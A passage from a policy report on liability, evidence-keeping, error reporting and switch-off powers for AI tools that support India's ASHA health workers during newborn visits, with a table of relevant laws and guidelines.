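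Other advisory texts add more principles than remedies. The national AI governance guidelines of 2025 hold that existing laws can deal with most AI risks and that India does not need a separate AI law for now. That conclusion seems premature for cases where a family has a claim over a free public app. The Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR) included accountability and liability among the principles in its 2023 ethical guidelines on AI in health.

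The World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance in 2024 on large multimodal models, which can work with several kinds of input, such as text, images and sound. The guidance recommends that independent auditors assess such models after release when health services use them on a large scale, and that governments publish the results. It also discusses no-fault compensation, which would suit both hypothetical errors because a family could get help without showing which of six parties was to blame.

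| Text | Force | What it offers after a wrong summary or prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Medical Devices Rules 2017 | Binding | Reports, corrections and recalls, if the tool counts as a device |
| CDSCO's software guidance, 2026 | Explains the Rules | A way to judge whether the tool is a device, and its class |
| Consumer Protection Act 2019 | Binding | Compensation, if software and free care are covered |
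| Data protection Act 2023 and its rules | Binding, in stages | Fines for incomplete or inaccurate data |
| ICMR ethical guidelines, 2023 | Advisory | Ethical principles |
| National AI governance guidelines, 2025 | Advisory | General principles, with reliance on existing law |
| Health ministry's AI strategy, 2026 | Advisory | A list of parties who may be liable |
| WHO guidance on multimodal models, 2024 | Advisory | Independent audits and ideas for compensation |

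None of these gives an ASHA clear protection when she follows a bad prompt or overrides a good one. But a state can write many of the remedies below into its contract with the developer and its instructions to staff without waiting for a new law.

### Keeping the evidence

An investigator looking into a wrong summary needs the original audio, the transcript, the draft, the ASHA's changes and the note the ANM read. For a wrong prompt, the investigator needs the facts the ASHA entered, the exact words she saw, and the version of the model, instructions and rules that produced those words. Without the version number, a developer may test the current model, get the right answer and conclude that the ASHA misread her screen.

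Storing recordings of the visits would be cheap. A 15-minute recording takes about 1.8 megabytes at a quality good enough for speech. If every ASHA recorded six visits to each of 20 newborns a year, India would have about 120 million recordings annually. Keeping each one for 42 days, the period the newborn visits cover, would take about 25 terabytes at any time. At two US cents per gigabyte per month, that costs around $500 a month, before backups and security.

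The greater drawback of keeping audio is the loss of privacy. But a programme that deletes all audio after a few days may destroy the evidence before anyone knows that a baby is ill. It could make an exception for newborn visits, keep those recordings for 42 days, and require two people to agree before anyone opens one. It could keep a recording longer if it is under investigation. Parents should be able to refuse this and still get the visit.

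Logs can also be used to monitor ASHAs. Ramjee and colleagues warn that a government might want to use chatbot records to judge performance and decide incentives. An ASHA who expects this will ask the chatbot fewer questions. The department should bar supervisors from using the logs for pay or appraisal, and give an ASHA a copy of the relevant entries if anyone accuses her of an error.

### A doctor with the power to change the advice

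Each tool needs a named clinical owner, a doctor who approves its medical content, settles conflicts between official documents and reads error reports. During the ASHABot pilot, doctors on the research team looked after the chatbot's documents. A state with tens of thousands of ASHAs can't depend on a research team to keep doing that.

If the doctor costs Rs 200,000 a month and covers a state with 50,000 ASHAs, the post costs Rs 48 per ASHA per year. But it would achieve little if she could only send suggestions to the developer, because she would then be one more person to blame without the authority to fix anything. The contract should oblige the developer to correct a dangerous prompt within a fixed time, such as 24 hours, and to get her approval before changing the model.

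### Reporting errors and acting in good faith

Workers report problems more readily when they can't lose their jobs for it. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to send confidential reports to NASA instead of to the regulator that can suspend their licences, and those who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. A similar scheme for ASHAs could accept one-minute voice messages in any local language. A team outside the ASHAs' chain of supervision would remove the names, look for patterns and pass possible device faults to the developer, starting the 15-day clock.

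Under such a scheme, some careless workers will escape punishment, and someone will have to read every report, including the trivial and malicious ones. The scheme should exclude deliberate harm and invented visits but cover ordinary mistakes, including approving a note without reading it properly.

ASHAs also need protection when they have not made a mistake. A department could promise that an ASHA will not lose pay or work for following or overriding a prompt, as long as she makes the checks she was trained to make and honestly records what she saw. She should always be free to refer a newborn with a danger sign, whatever the app advises, and the family should get its fare back even if the baby turns out to be well. If this policy led to one extra trip per ASHA each year at Rs 500, it would cost about Rs 500 million a year nationally.

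In the second hypothetical error, this promise would protect the ASHA whether she waited or referred. In the first, it would not excuse her for missing a danger sign, but retraining would do more good than dismissal. The promise can't stop a family from suing her or going to the police, so the department should also pay for her lawyer and any damages.

### Switching a tool off

Someone outside the company that developed a tool needs the power to stop it if it is dangerous. The developer may hesitate because a shutdown damages its reputation and perhaps its income. The clinical owner and the district's chief medical officer should each be able to stop the tool alone, without first having to prove the fault.

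Shutting down a whole app because of one fault can also do harm. Suppose a faulty prompt delays care for four babies a week in a district, while the app's other alerts get six sick babies a week to hospital sooner. A two-week shutdown would spare eight babies a delay, but twelve others would reach hospital later. Turning off only the faulty prompt would spare the eight without affecting the twelve. Developers should therefore build a separate switch for each function and keep the previous version ready to restore.

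The ASHAs also have to know when alerts are switched off, because a phone with disabled alerts looks exactly like one whose app has found nothing wrong. The screen should show clearly that alerts are not working, and every ASHA should still carry the printed list of danger signs.
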